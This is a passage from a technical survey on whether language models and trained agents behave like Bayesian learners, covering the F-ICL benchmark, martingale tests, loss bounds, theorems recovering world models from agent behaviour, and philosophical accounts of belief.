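Larger models were better at identifying the type, yet their predicted ratings were farther from the reference. Some of this gap may reflect missing information rather than a failure to use their beliefs about the type. The reference used how often each type gives a film one star, two stars and so on, while the models were given only the averages. Suppose a type's ratings from one to five stars have probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. A model that puts all its probability on four stars, the most likely rating, is 0.60 from the correct distribution. A model that gives all five ratings equal probability is only 0.25 away. Some of the smaller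 models' apparent advantage may therefore come from spreading probability more evenly across the ratings.

Better evidence comes from asking a model for the user's type, then adding its best guess to the question about the rating. This lowered the rating error for some models, though modestly and unevenly. In another task, models judged how urgently simulated patients needed care, where some patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, but their error in judging urgency stayed roughly the same. Naming the inferred style in the question reduced the error for several of the medium-sized and large models. If a model can identify the style but judges better when reminded of it, it was not fully using that information before. This comparison needs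 no Bayesian reference because it compares each model's answers with its own answers to a different question.

The same suite has a task with no reference. Models read 100 accounts of social conflicts from Reddit and predicted whether the community had blamed the writer. They gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault when a simulated writer told the story in conversation than when they read the same facts passively. The larger models reduced this bias as more of the story came out. The task design requires that the writer's tone, whether defensive or apologetic, not change the final verdicts, and it had no clear effect on them. This requirement also depends on a prior, since someone who thought that guilty people are more defensive could reasonably treat tone as evidence.

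### A reference built from every short program

Ozelim and Zenil (2026) chose a much broader prior in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. Their benchmark, F-ICL, uses a tiny programming language with five instructions, which move along a row of bits, flip them, and repeat steps in a loop. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and favoured shorter ones, dividing a program's prior weight by 4 or 8 for each extra instruction. Some parts of the benchmark also penalise long running times.

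The posterior predictive then follows by elimination. One discards every program that contradicts the examples and adds up the weights of the rest according to what they output next. If a one-instruction program with weight 1/64 outputs 0, and two longer programs with weight 1/256 each output 1, the forecast for 0 is

$$\frac{1/64}{1/64+2/256}=\frac23.$$

Models are scored on two tasks. In *induction*, a model sees up to eight inputs and a hidden program's output for each, and must give the output for a new input. In *continuation*, it sees a program's output one bit at a time and forecasts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end of the string.

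Scores depend on the average Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$ from the reference. The baseline types 0, 1 or "end" at random with equal probability, and its divergence is $D_0$. Ozelim and Zenil describe this as a loop-free prior, because a machine that could only print symbols would produce the same distribution. If the worst possible predictor has divergence $D_w$, the anchored score is

$$S=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{D}{2D_0} & \text{if } D\le D_0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{D_w-D}{2(D_w-D_0)} & \text{if } D>D_0.\end{cases}$$

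The reference scores 1, the baseline ½ and the worst predictor 0. Above ½, the score increases linearly with the fraction of the baseline's divergence that a model removes. This resembles the fraction of the gap closed, but it uses Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of excess log loss.

To check that the benchmark can separate Bayesian inference from simpler rules, Ozelim and Zenil first drew 300 tasks directly from a version of the prior. After twelve examples, a rule that forecast from output frequencies and ignored the inputs still lost 2.2 bits more than the reference, and a rule that copied the output of the most similar input lost about 13 bits more. Both rules were easy to tell apart from the reference on these tasks.

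They then tested 105 language model set-ups, some of which were the same model at different numerical precisions. The best answered 92% of the induction questions correctly after eight examples. Of the 46 distinct models whose probabilities were available, 45 were farther from the reference than the baseline was. The table shows some of the scores.

| Predictor | Anchored score |
|---|---|
| Exact reference | 1 |
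| Average of the reference's forecasts at each stage | 0.73 |
| One fixed table of the reference's average output frequencies | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.51 |
| Random typing | 0.50 |
| Frequencies of symbol pairs seen so far | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.43 |
| Frequencies of symbols seen so far | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o had one of the best accuracies, 92%, and GPT-5.6 had 86%, so right answers don't guarantee a high score here. Researchers can calculate this score only if the provider reveals the model's probabilities. Ozelim and Zenil found in July 2026 that, of four leading developers, only OpenAI still revealed them for its newest models, and only with reasoning switched off. The scores of such models are therefore weak evidence of how they perform when they reason at length.

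### How much does distance from that reference show?

Ozelim and Zenil give several reasons for caution, which together mean that the low scores do not show a failure to update. The models were not given the prior. Their prompts mentioned a fixed program but not the programming language, the limit of 13 instructions or the weights. A low score can therefore reflect a different prior over what "a program" is likely to do. Ozelim and Zenil say that the obvious control, which they have not yet run, is to describe the whole set-up to the models and test them again.

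The test strings also do not follow the prior, because the researchers selected equal numbers of each length from three to eight bits and equal numbers of simple, medium and complex strings. This makes the test more varied, but it includes many strings that are improbable under the prior. The reference's average loss on the continuation task was 2.65 bits per position, compared with 1.59 for random typing. Of the 80 set-ups scored on both tasks, 39 predicted the strings better than the reference did. A language model can therefore score low and still predict the strings better than the reference it is scored against.

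Disagreement about when strings end accounts for 89% of the models' divergence from the reference on the continuation task. No test string had fewer than three bits, yet the reference gave an average probability of 0.82 to an ending after two. At the very start of a string, where an ending was impossible, the median model gave it a probability of 0.44. When only the choice between 0 and 1 is counted, 69 of 80 set-ups are still farther from the reference than the baseline is, with an average divergence of 0.121 bits against the baseline's 0.057. The main result still holds, but the effect is about two thirds smaller. The order of the models changes, so the comparisons of large and small models, or of old and new ones, mostly reflect how they handle endings.

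In the induction task, many of the comparisons cannot distinguish good models from bad ones. The score rescales the model's probabilities over a short list of outputs that are still possible under the reference. In 63% of all cases, and 93% of those with all eight examples, the evidence leaves only one candidate on the list. The rescaled probability of that candidate is 1 for every predictor, including the worst.

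Models often got a question right and then, after another consistent example, got it wrong. This happened 6,545 times, against 13,702 changes from wrong to right. A perfect Bayesian can also lose a right answer this way. Suppose the true program has a prior weight of 0.2 and outputs A. A false one with weight 0.5 also outputs A, and another with weight 0.3 outputs B. The best answer is A, with probability 0.7. If the next example eliminates only the program with weight 0.5, the best answer becomes B, with probability 0.6. The reference also lost right answers, about once for every nine gains, but it always recovered them by the last example. The models were still wrong at that point on 24% of the questions they had once solved. This is reason to doubt that they were Bayesian, but Ozelim and Zenil rightly do not claim it proves that no prior could explain the results.

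### The martingale test

We can also compare a model's forecasts with one another, without any outside reference. If the order of the flips doesn't matter, the next flip and the tenth flip from now must have the same probability of heads, given what has happened so far. Both probabilities equal the coin's average bias under the current belief state. So if a predictor samples future flips from its own forecasts and then forecasts again, the new forecast should on average equal the old one, which is called the *martingale property*.

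After three heads and one tail, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the predictor imagines another head, its forecast rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a tail, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23.$$

The forecaster that expects the rarer side to catch up fails this test. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 1/3. After one more imagined flip, its forecast is 1/4 if the flip is heads and 1/2 if it is tails, which averages to 5/12 when weighted by its own probabilities. The average should still be 1/3, because an imagined flip adds no information.

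Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the main coin experiment, they gave each model 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had it generate either 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the average stayed constant and whether later flips related to earlier ones as they would for a Bayesian predictor. They set limits on random variation by running the same procedure on a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior. After 50 observed flips, replacing that prior with the very lopsided Beta(1, 11) barely changed the limits.

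With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the limits; the main exception was GPT-4. With 100 flips, deviations were much more common. The models did worse on normally distributed numbers, where only GPT-3.5 passed in the setting shown in Falck and colleagues' main results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a simple medical task written in words.

The researchers then looked at how uncertain the models were about the coin's bias. Each run of generated flips gives an estimate of the bias, and these estimates should vary less between runs when the model is given more real flips. The variation shrank at nearly the Bayesian rate for GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that these models learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

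That conclusion is right for exact Bayesian learning from exchangeable data, but a failure on long sequences is weak evidence against approximate Bayesian learning because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore rely mainly on the shorter sequences. All the models they tested are now years old.

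A model can also fail the test despite having a consistent prior. That prior might allow for a coin's bias to drift, or for people to avoid long runs when they write out random flips. The model could then give heads a different probability on the tenth flip from now than on the next one and still obey the laws of probability. The test checks whether the model treats the flips as exchangeable, and the prompt may not specify that they are.

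Passing proves less than one might expect too. A predictor that always answers ½ passes. So does the discounted rule from the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues. If its current forecast is $p=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, its average forecast after one imagined flip is

$$\frac{\gamma\alpha+p}{\gamma(\alpha+\beta)+1}=\frac{p\,[\gamma(\alpha+\beta)+1]}{\gamma(\alpha+\beta)+1}=p,$$

whatever the value of $\gamma$. Yet the rule is very sensitive to order. With $\gamma=0.88$ and starting counts of 1 and 1, it forecasts 0.36 after five heads followed by five tails, and 0.64 after the same flips in reverse. Reordering the evidence would expose this rule at once, so researchers should use both tests.

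### Later work on the same property

Later papers have defended the Bayesian account and extended the test. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects refute an exact match with any Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data, but proposes measuring how much they increase log loss. In the example above, forecasting 0.36 when the best forecast is ½ adds 0.059 bits of expected log loss. Measuring the size of the error suits a claim about approximation better than a yes-or-no verdict does. It again requires a reference prior, although with a long record of coin flips most reasonable priors would give nearly the same figure.

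The martingale property can also help describe a model's uncertainty. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) shows that an exchangeable predictor's forecasts converge to a limit as the generated sequence grows, and that this limit acts as the hidden parameter. Aswadi and colleagues use this principle to recover a network's implicit prior from long continuations. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the assumption of exchangeability and applies the martingale property directly to the series of answers a language model generates for one question. If the property holds, the distribution of answers still converges to a limit, so the model's uncertainty can be described without assuming that order is irrelevant.

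*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to beliefs that change during reasoning. It fits a line predicting the change in a model's stated probability from its starting value. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero, because someone who could predict which way their belief would move should already have moved it. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

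But when the new evidence comes from outside the model, this score depends on the prior. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to claims that are true 60% of the time and 0.1 to claims that are true 40% of the time, and then learns which claims are true. Its probability falls by an average of 0.3 in the first group and rises by an average of 0.3 in the second, so the slope of the change against the starting probability is −0.75. The agent updated perfectly, so the slope comes entirely from its overconfident prior.

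### A limit on total loss

Another test sets a limit on how much a Bayesian can lose before it learns the truth. Let $Q$ be a Bayesian mixture that gives the true hypothesis $h^*$ a prior weight of $w$. The probability that $Q$ gives to a sequence $x$ is a sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least as large as the true hypothesis's own contribution:

$$Q(x)\ \ge\ w\,h^*(x).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

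$$-\log_2 Q(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 h^*(x)+\log_2\frac1w.$$

The mixture's total loss therefore never exceeds the truth's by more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however long the sequence is. With eight equally likely coins, this is the 3-bit limit on the Bayes-optimal predictor's total regret. If the truth is a program with only one possible output, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, which is 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024.

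The budget also limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the mixture's top guess is wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least one bit. With a budget of 10 bits, the top guess can therefore be wrong at most ten times, however long the sequence is.

Ozelim and Zenil applied this to the continuation task. Their 80 set-ups and 300 strings gave 23,998 usable trajectories, each recording one model's forecasts of one string. By the end of the string, the model had lost more than 10 bits in 86.7% of trajectories and more than 20 bits in 39.3%. These percentages would vary with the choice of models and strings, and the lower ends of their 95% ranges are 68.3% and 20.9%.

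A loss above 10 bits rules out that the model is a Bayesian mixture whose prior gave the true program a weight of 1/1,024 or more. It doesn't rule out smaller weights, which are quite reasonable here. The exact reference, which is Bayesian by construction, lost about 17 bits per string (2.65 bits per position over an average of 6.5 positions), while the models lost about 22.

Random typing is a baseline for judging the 10-bit threshold. It ignores all the evidence and loses 1.585 bits per symbol, so it loses more than 10 bits on the half of the strings with at least six binary digits. It never loses more than 20, because it loses only 14.3 bits on the longest string. The models did worse than this baseline, mainly because of how they handled endings. Counting only the choice between 0 and 1, they lost more than 10 bits on 26.1% of trajectories and more than 20 bits on 8.4%.

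Comparing a model's loss with the reference's is more informative, because it accounts for strings that are surprising under the reference too. By the same argument, a mixture that gives the entire reference a weight of $w$ can't fall more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits behind it. The models fell more than 10 bits behind on 29.6% of trajectories. One such string is enough to show that a model isn't a mixture that gives this reference a weight of 1/1,024 or more.

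The loss budget is fixed for any given prior, so the loss per step must approach zero on a long enough sequence. On F-ICL's strings, the models' loss was still 2.3 bits per step over the fifth to eighth positions, but 1.7 bits of that came from endings. The loss on the strings' binary digits was 0.59 bits per step and falling, as it should for a Bayesian learner.

Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that no finite test can exclude every prior. One can always construct a mixture that copies a model's forecasts up to the last test symbol and gives the truth a tiny weight. The budget is therefore a real test only if researchers decide beforehand how small a weight they will accept, and then use sequences long enough to use up the budget. The longest programs in F-ICL have a prior weight of about $2^{-38}$ before any penalty for running time, which allows a loss of 38 bits. Even a model that guessed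 at random would need 24 symbols to lose that much, and F-ICL's longest strings have nine, including the end marker.

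## What does low regret imply about an agent's beliefs?

Low regret implies that an agent tracks the differences between histories that matter for its tasks, which may be far less than a full belief state. In the two-pull bandit, for example, an agent with no memory comes within 0.8% of the optimal return by always taking the safe option. Some recent theorems derive belief-like memory from low regret, but only for tasks where the right choice depends on what the agent has seen. They also guarantee accurate beliefs only when regret is very small.

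### Why beliefs can suffice without being necessary

An agent can act optimally by updating a belief state and choosing its actions from that state alone. As Nayebi points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), this standard result doesn't show that every optimal agent must work this way.

In a well-known 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried to prove that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that they proved only the much weaker claim that every optimal regulator that avoids needless randomness is *equivalent* to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it. A regulator can behave the same way without working out the state, and one that always takes the same action may even count as a "model".

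Meng and colleagues give an example in which three numbers can replace the belief state. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which moves an object to an uncertain position $Y$ on a plane. The cost is the squared distance from a target $g$, so an action's expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\|Y-g\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|Y\|^2-2g\cdot\mathbb{E}[Y]+\|g\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for both actions. To compare them, the agent needs only the difference in $\mathbb{E}\|Y\|^2$, which is one number, and the difference in $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which is two numbers. These three numbers determine the best action for every target, however complicated the distribution over the object's hidden state. They are averages under the belief state, but they are not enough to reconstruct it.

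Wentworth describes conditions under which an agent does need the whole posterior. The agent receives information in two stages and has to store something in between. The second stage determines which "game" it plays. If every pair of different posteriors calls for different strategies in at least one game, an optimal agent must store enough to tell all the posteriors apart. If it also stores as little as possible, its memory corresponds exactly to the posterior, although it can encode the posterior in any way. Trained agents are rarely exactly optimal or minimal. Nayebi's theorems assume only low average regret, and most of them do not require minimal memory.

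### The cost of a wrong bet

Nayebi derives these theorems from bets on future observations. After a history $h$, the agent receives a planned sequence of actions and a description of an event, such as "the next two flips both land heads". It bets for or against the event, the actions are carried out, and it wins if its bet was right. Let $p$ be the event's posterior predictive probability, which is its probability given the history and the actions. The margin is $m=|p-\tfrac12|$.

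The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its chance of winning falls by $2mw$. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best available chance of winning, so

$$\delta=\frac{2mw}{\tfrac12+m}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

Regret is measured against the best bet given the history the agent has seen, so a Bayes-optimal agent has zero regret however uncertain it is. The table shows how often an agent with a regret of 2% could make the wrong bet at different margins.

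| Margin | Chance of winning with the better bet | Regret if always wrong | Probability of the wrong bet at 2% regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 3.9% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 67% | 3% |
| 0.40 | 90% | 89% | 2% |

When an event is almost a coin flip, an agent can guess at random and still have low regret. A useful bound therefore depends on how many of the tests have a large margin. If a fraction $f$ of them have a margin of at least $\gamma$, and the average regret over all tests is $\bar\delta$, then

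$$\text{average probability of the wrong bet on those tests}\ \le\ \frac{\bar\delta}{f\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}}.$$

With an average regret of 2% and half the tests at a margin of at least 0.25, the limit is $0.02/(0.5\times0.667)$, or 6%. If only one test in twenty had such a margin, the limit would be 60%, which is worse than guessing. Because the 6% is an average, the agent could be certain of the wrong answer on 6% of the high-margin tests and right on all the others.

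Nayebi says this theorem shows that predictive modelling is necessary, but the inequality shows only that the agent usually bets correctly on those tests. Nayebi also requires the event to be clearly likely in some tests and clearly unlikely in others, which excludes an agent that always bets the same way. An agent could still bet correctly without memory if the right answer to each question were the same after every history.

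### Which histories must memory keep apart?

Nayebi's theorem about memory closes this loophole by having the agent bet on the same event after two different histories. For example, an agent might remember only the last flip of the uniform-prior coin. The next flip lands heads with probability 6/8 after one tail and then five heads, but 2/8 after five tails and then one head. Both histories end in a head, so the agent bets on heads with the same probability $q$ after each. It makes the wrong bet with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second. These average to ½ whatever $q$ is, so the agent's average regret is $\tfrac12\times0.667$, or one third.

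In general, draw a pair of histories and a test at random. Let $A$ be the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories and the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

$$\bar\delta\ \ge\ \frac{A}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

If average regret is 2% and $\gamma$ is 0.25, $A$ can be at most 6%. This bound is Nayebi's most direct result about beliefs because it limits which histories the agent can treat as the same.

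The agent can still merge histories that never require opposite bets. If every bet is on the next flip of the uniform-prior coin, the agent only has to remember how many more heads than tails it has seen, because another head is more likely than not exactly when heads are ahead. The lead is two both after two heads and after 39 heads and 37 tails. Adding a bet that the next *two* flips both land heads to the task family would force the agent to distinguish these records, and so to remember more than the lead. The probability of two more heads is $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45=0.60$ after the short record and $\tfrac{40}{78}\cdot\tfrac{41}{79}=0.27$ after the long one.

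### Two beliefs behind the same bets

Even perfect play on every bet of this kind may not reveal how confident an agent is. Suppose a coin has heads on both sides with probability $r > 1/2$, and otherwise has tails on both sides. Before the first flip, any event about future flips has probability 0, $1-r$, $r$ or 1. The best bet is for the event if it includes the all-heads sequence and against it otherwise, whether $r$ is 0.51 or 0.99. The first flip shows which coin it is, so later bets don't depend on $r$ either.

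On these fair bets, an agent that is 51% sure of heads bets the same way as one that is 99% sure. Nayebi proves the general point using an equivalent environment with four hidden states. Log loss would distinguish the two agents on the first flip. If the correct probability is 0.99, a forecast of 0.51 has an expected log loss 0.89 bits above the Bayes-optimal loss, even though the agent's regret on the bets is zero.

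### Recovering probabilities from many thresholds

To measure confidence, Nayebi replaces the bet against the event with a lottery that wins with a known probability $\lambda$. The agent should bet on the event when $p$ is above $\lambda$ and take the lottery when $p$ is below it. The last pull of the two-pull bandit is a choice of this kind with $\lambda=0.55$. If the experimenter offers many evenly spaced values of $\lambda$, the fraction of these values at which the agent bets on the event is an estimate $\hat p$ of the probability it acts on.

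Suppose the correct probability is $p$, but the agent acts on $p+e$. It chooses wrongly only when $\lambda$ lies between the two, and then it loses $\lambda-p$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its loss is

$$\int_p^{p+e}(\lambda-p)\,d\lambda=\frac{e^2}{2}.$$

If the correct probability is 0.6 and the agent acts on 0.7, it chooses wrongly at a tenth of the thresholds and loses an average of 0.05 at each of those, or 0.005 overall. Halving the error would halve both the number of wrong choices and the average loss from each, so regret would fall to a quarter. Small errors in belief therefore add very little regret, and low regret is only weak evidence that they are absent.

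Nayebi's recovery theorem reverses this calculation. With $K$ thresholds and an average regret of $\bar\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]\ \le\ 2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

The last term allows for the spaces between thresholds. The table gives the resulting limits on the root-mean-square error, in percentage points.

| Average regret | Ten thresholds | Unlimited thresholds |
|---|---|---|
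| 5% | 32 | 32 |
| 1% | 15 | 14 |
| 0.125% | 7 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |

The theorem allows an agent with 1% regret to treat an event of probability 0.60 as if its probability were 0.45 or 0.75. For the theorem to guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points, regret must be no more than 0.125%, even with arbitrarily many thresholds. The true limits are sometimes tighter, because the proof replaces the best chance of winning with 1, which understates regret when that chance is lower. For an event of probability 0.5 and many thresholds, the largest possible error at 1% regret is between 10 and 11 percentage points.

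The same bets connect regret with divergence. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that squared error weights the regret at every threshold equally, while log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits the general form of this relationship to a 1989 theorem by Schervish. For a correct probability $p$ and a forecast $q$, the divergence in nats is

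$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int_p^q\frac{\lambda-p}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\,d\lambda.$$

The weight $1/(\lambda(1-\lambda))$ is never below 4, so the divergence is at least $4\times e^2/2$, or $2e^2$, which is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes. A small gap to Bayes therefore guarantees low average regret over evenly spaced thresholds, but the reverse does not hold. If an agent assigns a probability of one in a billion to an event whose true probability is 0.01, its average regret over those thresholds is only 0.00005, but its gap to Bayes is 0.218 bits.

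Nayebi also gives conditions under which threshold bets reveal how the correct predictions change after each new observation. The probabilities of a small set of tests must determine those of longer tests through fixed linear formulas. Regret must also be very low. With two such tests, two actions and two observations, the theorem's condition can hold only if average regret is below about 0.6%, even with unlimited thresholds and the most favourable histories.

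### World models in fully observed environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents that can see the full state of their environment. The researchers give the agent goals that may require several steps, and from its choices they recover the environment's *transition probabilities*, such as the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

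In a typical goal, the agent can aim for either at most $k$ successes in a series of attempts at the transition or more than $k$, and its first action commits it to one of these. If the transition has a probability of 0.3 and there are 100 attempts, an optimal agent changes its choice when $k$ is close to 30. Dividing the value of $k$ at which the agent switches by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the transition probability.

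If an agent achieves every goal with up to $n$ steps at least $1-\delta$ times as often as an optimal agent would, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about 7 percentage points. Raising $\delta$ to 0.5 increases it only to 10 percentage points. For a rare transition with $P=0.01$, the limit at $\delta=0.1$ is 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent this capable may therefore encode almost no information about rare transitions.

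According to this formula, an agent with a high failure rate must still have an accurate model if $n$ is large enough. This guarantee is stronger than the ones from threshold bets for two reasons. First, Richens and colleagues' bound applies to *every* goal, so the agent cannot do badly on a few goals and make up for it on the rest. Second, repeating the attempts turns a small difference in probability into a near-certain bet. Over 10,000 attempts, a transition with probability 0.52 almost certainly succeeds more than 5,000 times, so an agent that bet against this would almost always lose.

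Nayebi proves a version for average regret and for agents that choose at random. With $\gamma=0.25$, the average error is at most $1.73/\sqrt n+1.5\,\bar\delta$ plus a term proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of attempts. An average regret of 2% therefore adds 3 percentage points to the limit, compared with 20 for single threshold bets.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the paper's assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely on some goals but had low average regret. The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. For goals that concern only the next state, however, they prove that even an optimal agent's policy sets no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

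This knowledge differs from a belief about a new coin because the environment is the same throughout. An agent can therefore store the environment's transition probabilities in fixed weights and needs no memory of the current episode. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) draws this contrast with earlier work in which the agent receives the task as an input. An agent that must identify the task from its own experience has to hold that information in memory.

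The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues note that if we instead assume an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if it is wrong. This approach is useful for studying mistaken beliefs, but it requires assuming that the agent has a model.

### Does the task family contain the right bets?

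All these conclusions depend on which tasks the agent does well on. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much one can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, a deterministic optimal policy for $n$ states and $m$ actions provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, but describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore behave optimally on one task while knowing very little about the environment.

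Even when many goals are used, the recovered model can be unreliable if the agent fails at some of them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't competent across the goals used, there is a false model of the environment under which the same policy would count as competent. The agent's choices alone are therefore not enough to identify every transition probability.

The wording of the goals also matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that cannot see the full state. The extension works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves and an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The agent only needs to know which alternative is more likely, and after its first choice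 it can succeed by moving at random.

Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Nayebi's bets refer to observations, so they recover predictions about what the agent will observe. Two hidden worlds that produce the same observations after every sequence of actions cannot be told apart.

In practice, an agent can learn an accurate model from training on a few goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered one from an agent that had learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. The method used the agent's estimates of each action's value, which contain more information than its choices. Agents that performed better tended to have more accurate models.

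Experiments with recurrent networks fit the idea that agents keep only what their tasks require. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as networks learned to estimate the value of actions, their internal states shared more information with the correct beliefs about variables relevant to control, while information about irrelevant variables decreased. This change during training is better evidence than decoding a belief once, because decoding can succeed even on an untrained network.

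### Distinctions without a format

Nayebi's memory theorem limits what an agent can forget but allows it to remember anything else. An agent that stores a complete transcript never merges two histories, so it satisfies the theorem automatically. A transformer can look back over the whole history as long as it fits in its input, so keeping the relevant evidence is easy, and turning it into the right bet is harder. Low regret shows that the transformer gets most of the confident bets right, but a lookup table could do the same.

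Nayebi proves that two agents' memories must separate the same histories if their regret approaches zero and neither stores distinctions beyond those the confident bets require. Trained networks are unlikely to meet the second condition, since those of Mikulik and colleagues probably kept extra distinctions. Even if both conditions hold, one agent could store probabilities and the other arbitrary labels.

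The same limit applies to Nayebi's result on "informational modularity". If the tests fall into separate groups, low regret requires the agent to preserve the distinctions that matter for each group. It does not require a separate part of the network for each group, since one shared memory could preserve all the distinctions.

Richens and colleagues claim their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt recovers a causal model from an agent's behaviour without showing how, or whether, the agent represents it internally. That theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. Without further assumptions, many combinations of a goal and a model could explain the same behaviour.

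Nayebi's bets also don't show whether the agent uses the same information in its other actions, because it places each bet through a separate report that has no effect on the environment. System B, which reported the right probability but did not act on it, could win these bets as often as an ideal agent. To show that a belief guides the agent's other actions, researchers would have to measure regret on those actions too.

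## How close must behaviour be before approximate beliefs can be attributed?

How close an agent must come to Bayes-optimal behaviour depends on what counts as a belief and on how well a simpler description would explain the same behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour alone can ever suffice, so the same score may justify attributing a belief on some accounts but not others.

### Beliefs as the best prediction of behaviour

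*Interpretationists* hold that an agent has a belief if attributing it is part of the best way to predict what the agent does. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this works reliably over a wide range of behaviour, he counts the system as a believer.

Dennett doesn't count a lectern as a believer, because attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but everyone already knew that it would stay put. The same reasoning applies to an agent that always answers ½. One could call it a Bayesian who is certain that every coin is fair, but "it always answers ½" predicts its forecasts just as well.

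An agent that follows Laplace's rule is more interesting because one formula predicts its forecasts after all 31 histories of up to four flips. According to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Dennett's notion of a real pattern rests on this kind of compression. But we could also describe this agent as applying a formula, without mentioning beliefs. Describing it as having beliefs is useful if that also predicts its other behaviour, such as how it bets on the next two flips.

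Dennett thinks that observers can choose whether to use the method, but that how well it works is an objective fact, so belief is not a matter of opinion. When two interpretations work equally well, he sees no further fact about which is right. For example, the model that gave heads a probability of 3/4 after one head might have an unusual prior or might count every flip twice. If nothing else in its behaviour distinguishes these descriptions, an interpretationist has nothing left to find out, but someone who thinks that beliefs are internal states would look inside the model for a counter that goes up by two after each flip.

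Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests a limit on what a network can believe. The state we might describe as a thermostat's belief that the room is too cold is hardly about temperature, because the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. Adding more ways to sense and act narrows down what the device's states are about, and Dennett sees no point between thermostat and person at which real belief begins. A network trained on strings of zeros and ones has no connection to coins, so at most it has beliefs about how often ones occur in the string.

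### Can a lookup table have beliefs?

*Representationalists* hold that believing something typically involves having an internal representation with that content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). On Jerry Fodor's version, the representation must also be ready for use in reasoning and in deciding what to do. The earlier System B would fail Fodor's condition because it stored and reported the right probability but did not use it when classifying.

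Ned Block gave the best-known argument that behaviour isn't enough in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length in a table and looks up each reply. It would talk like an intelligent person, but only because intelligent people had written the table. A table of 31 coin forecasts is a small version of the same machine.

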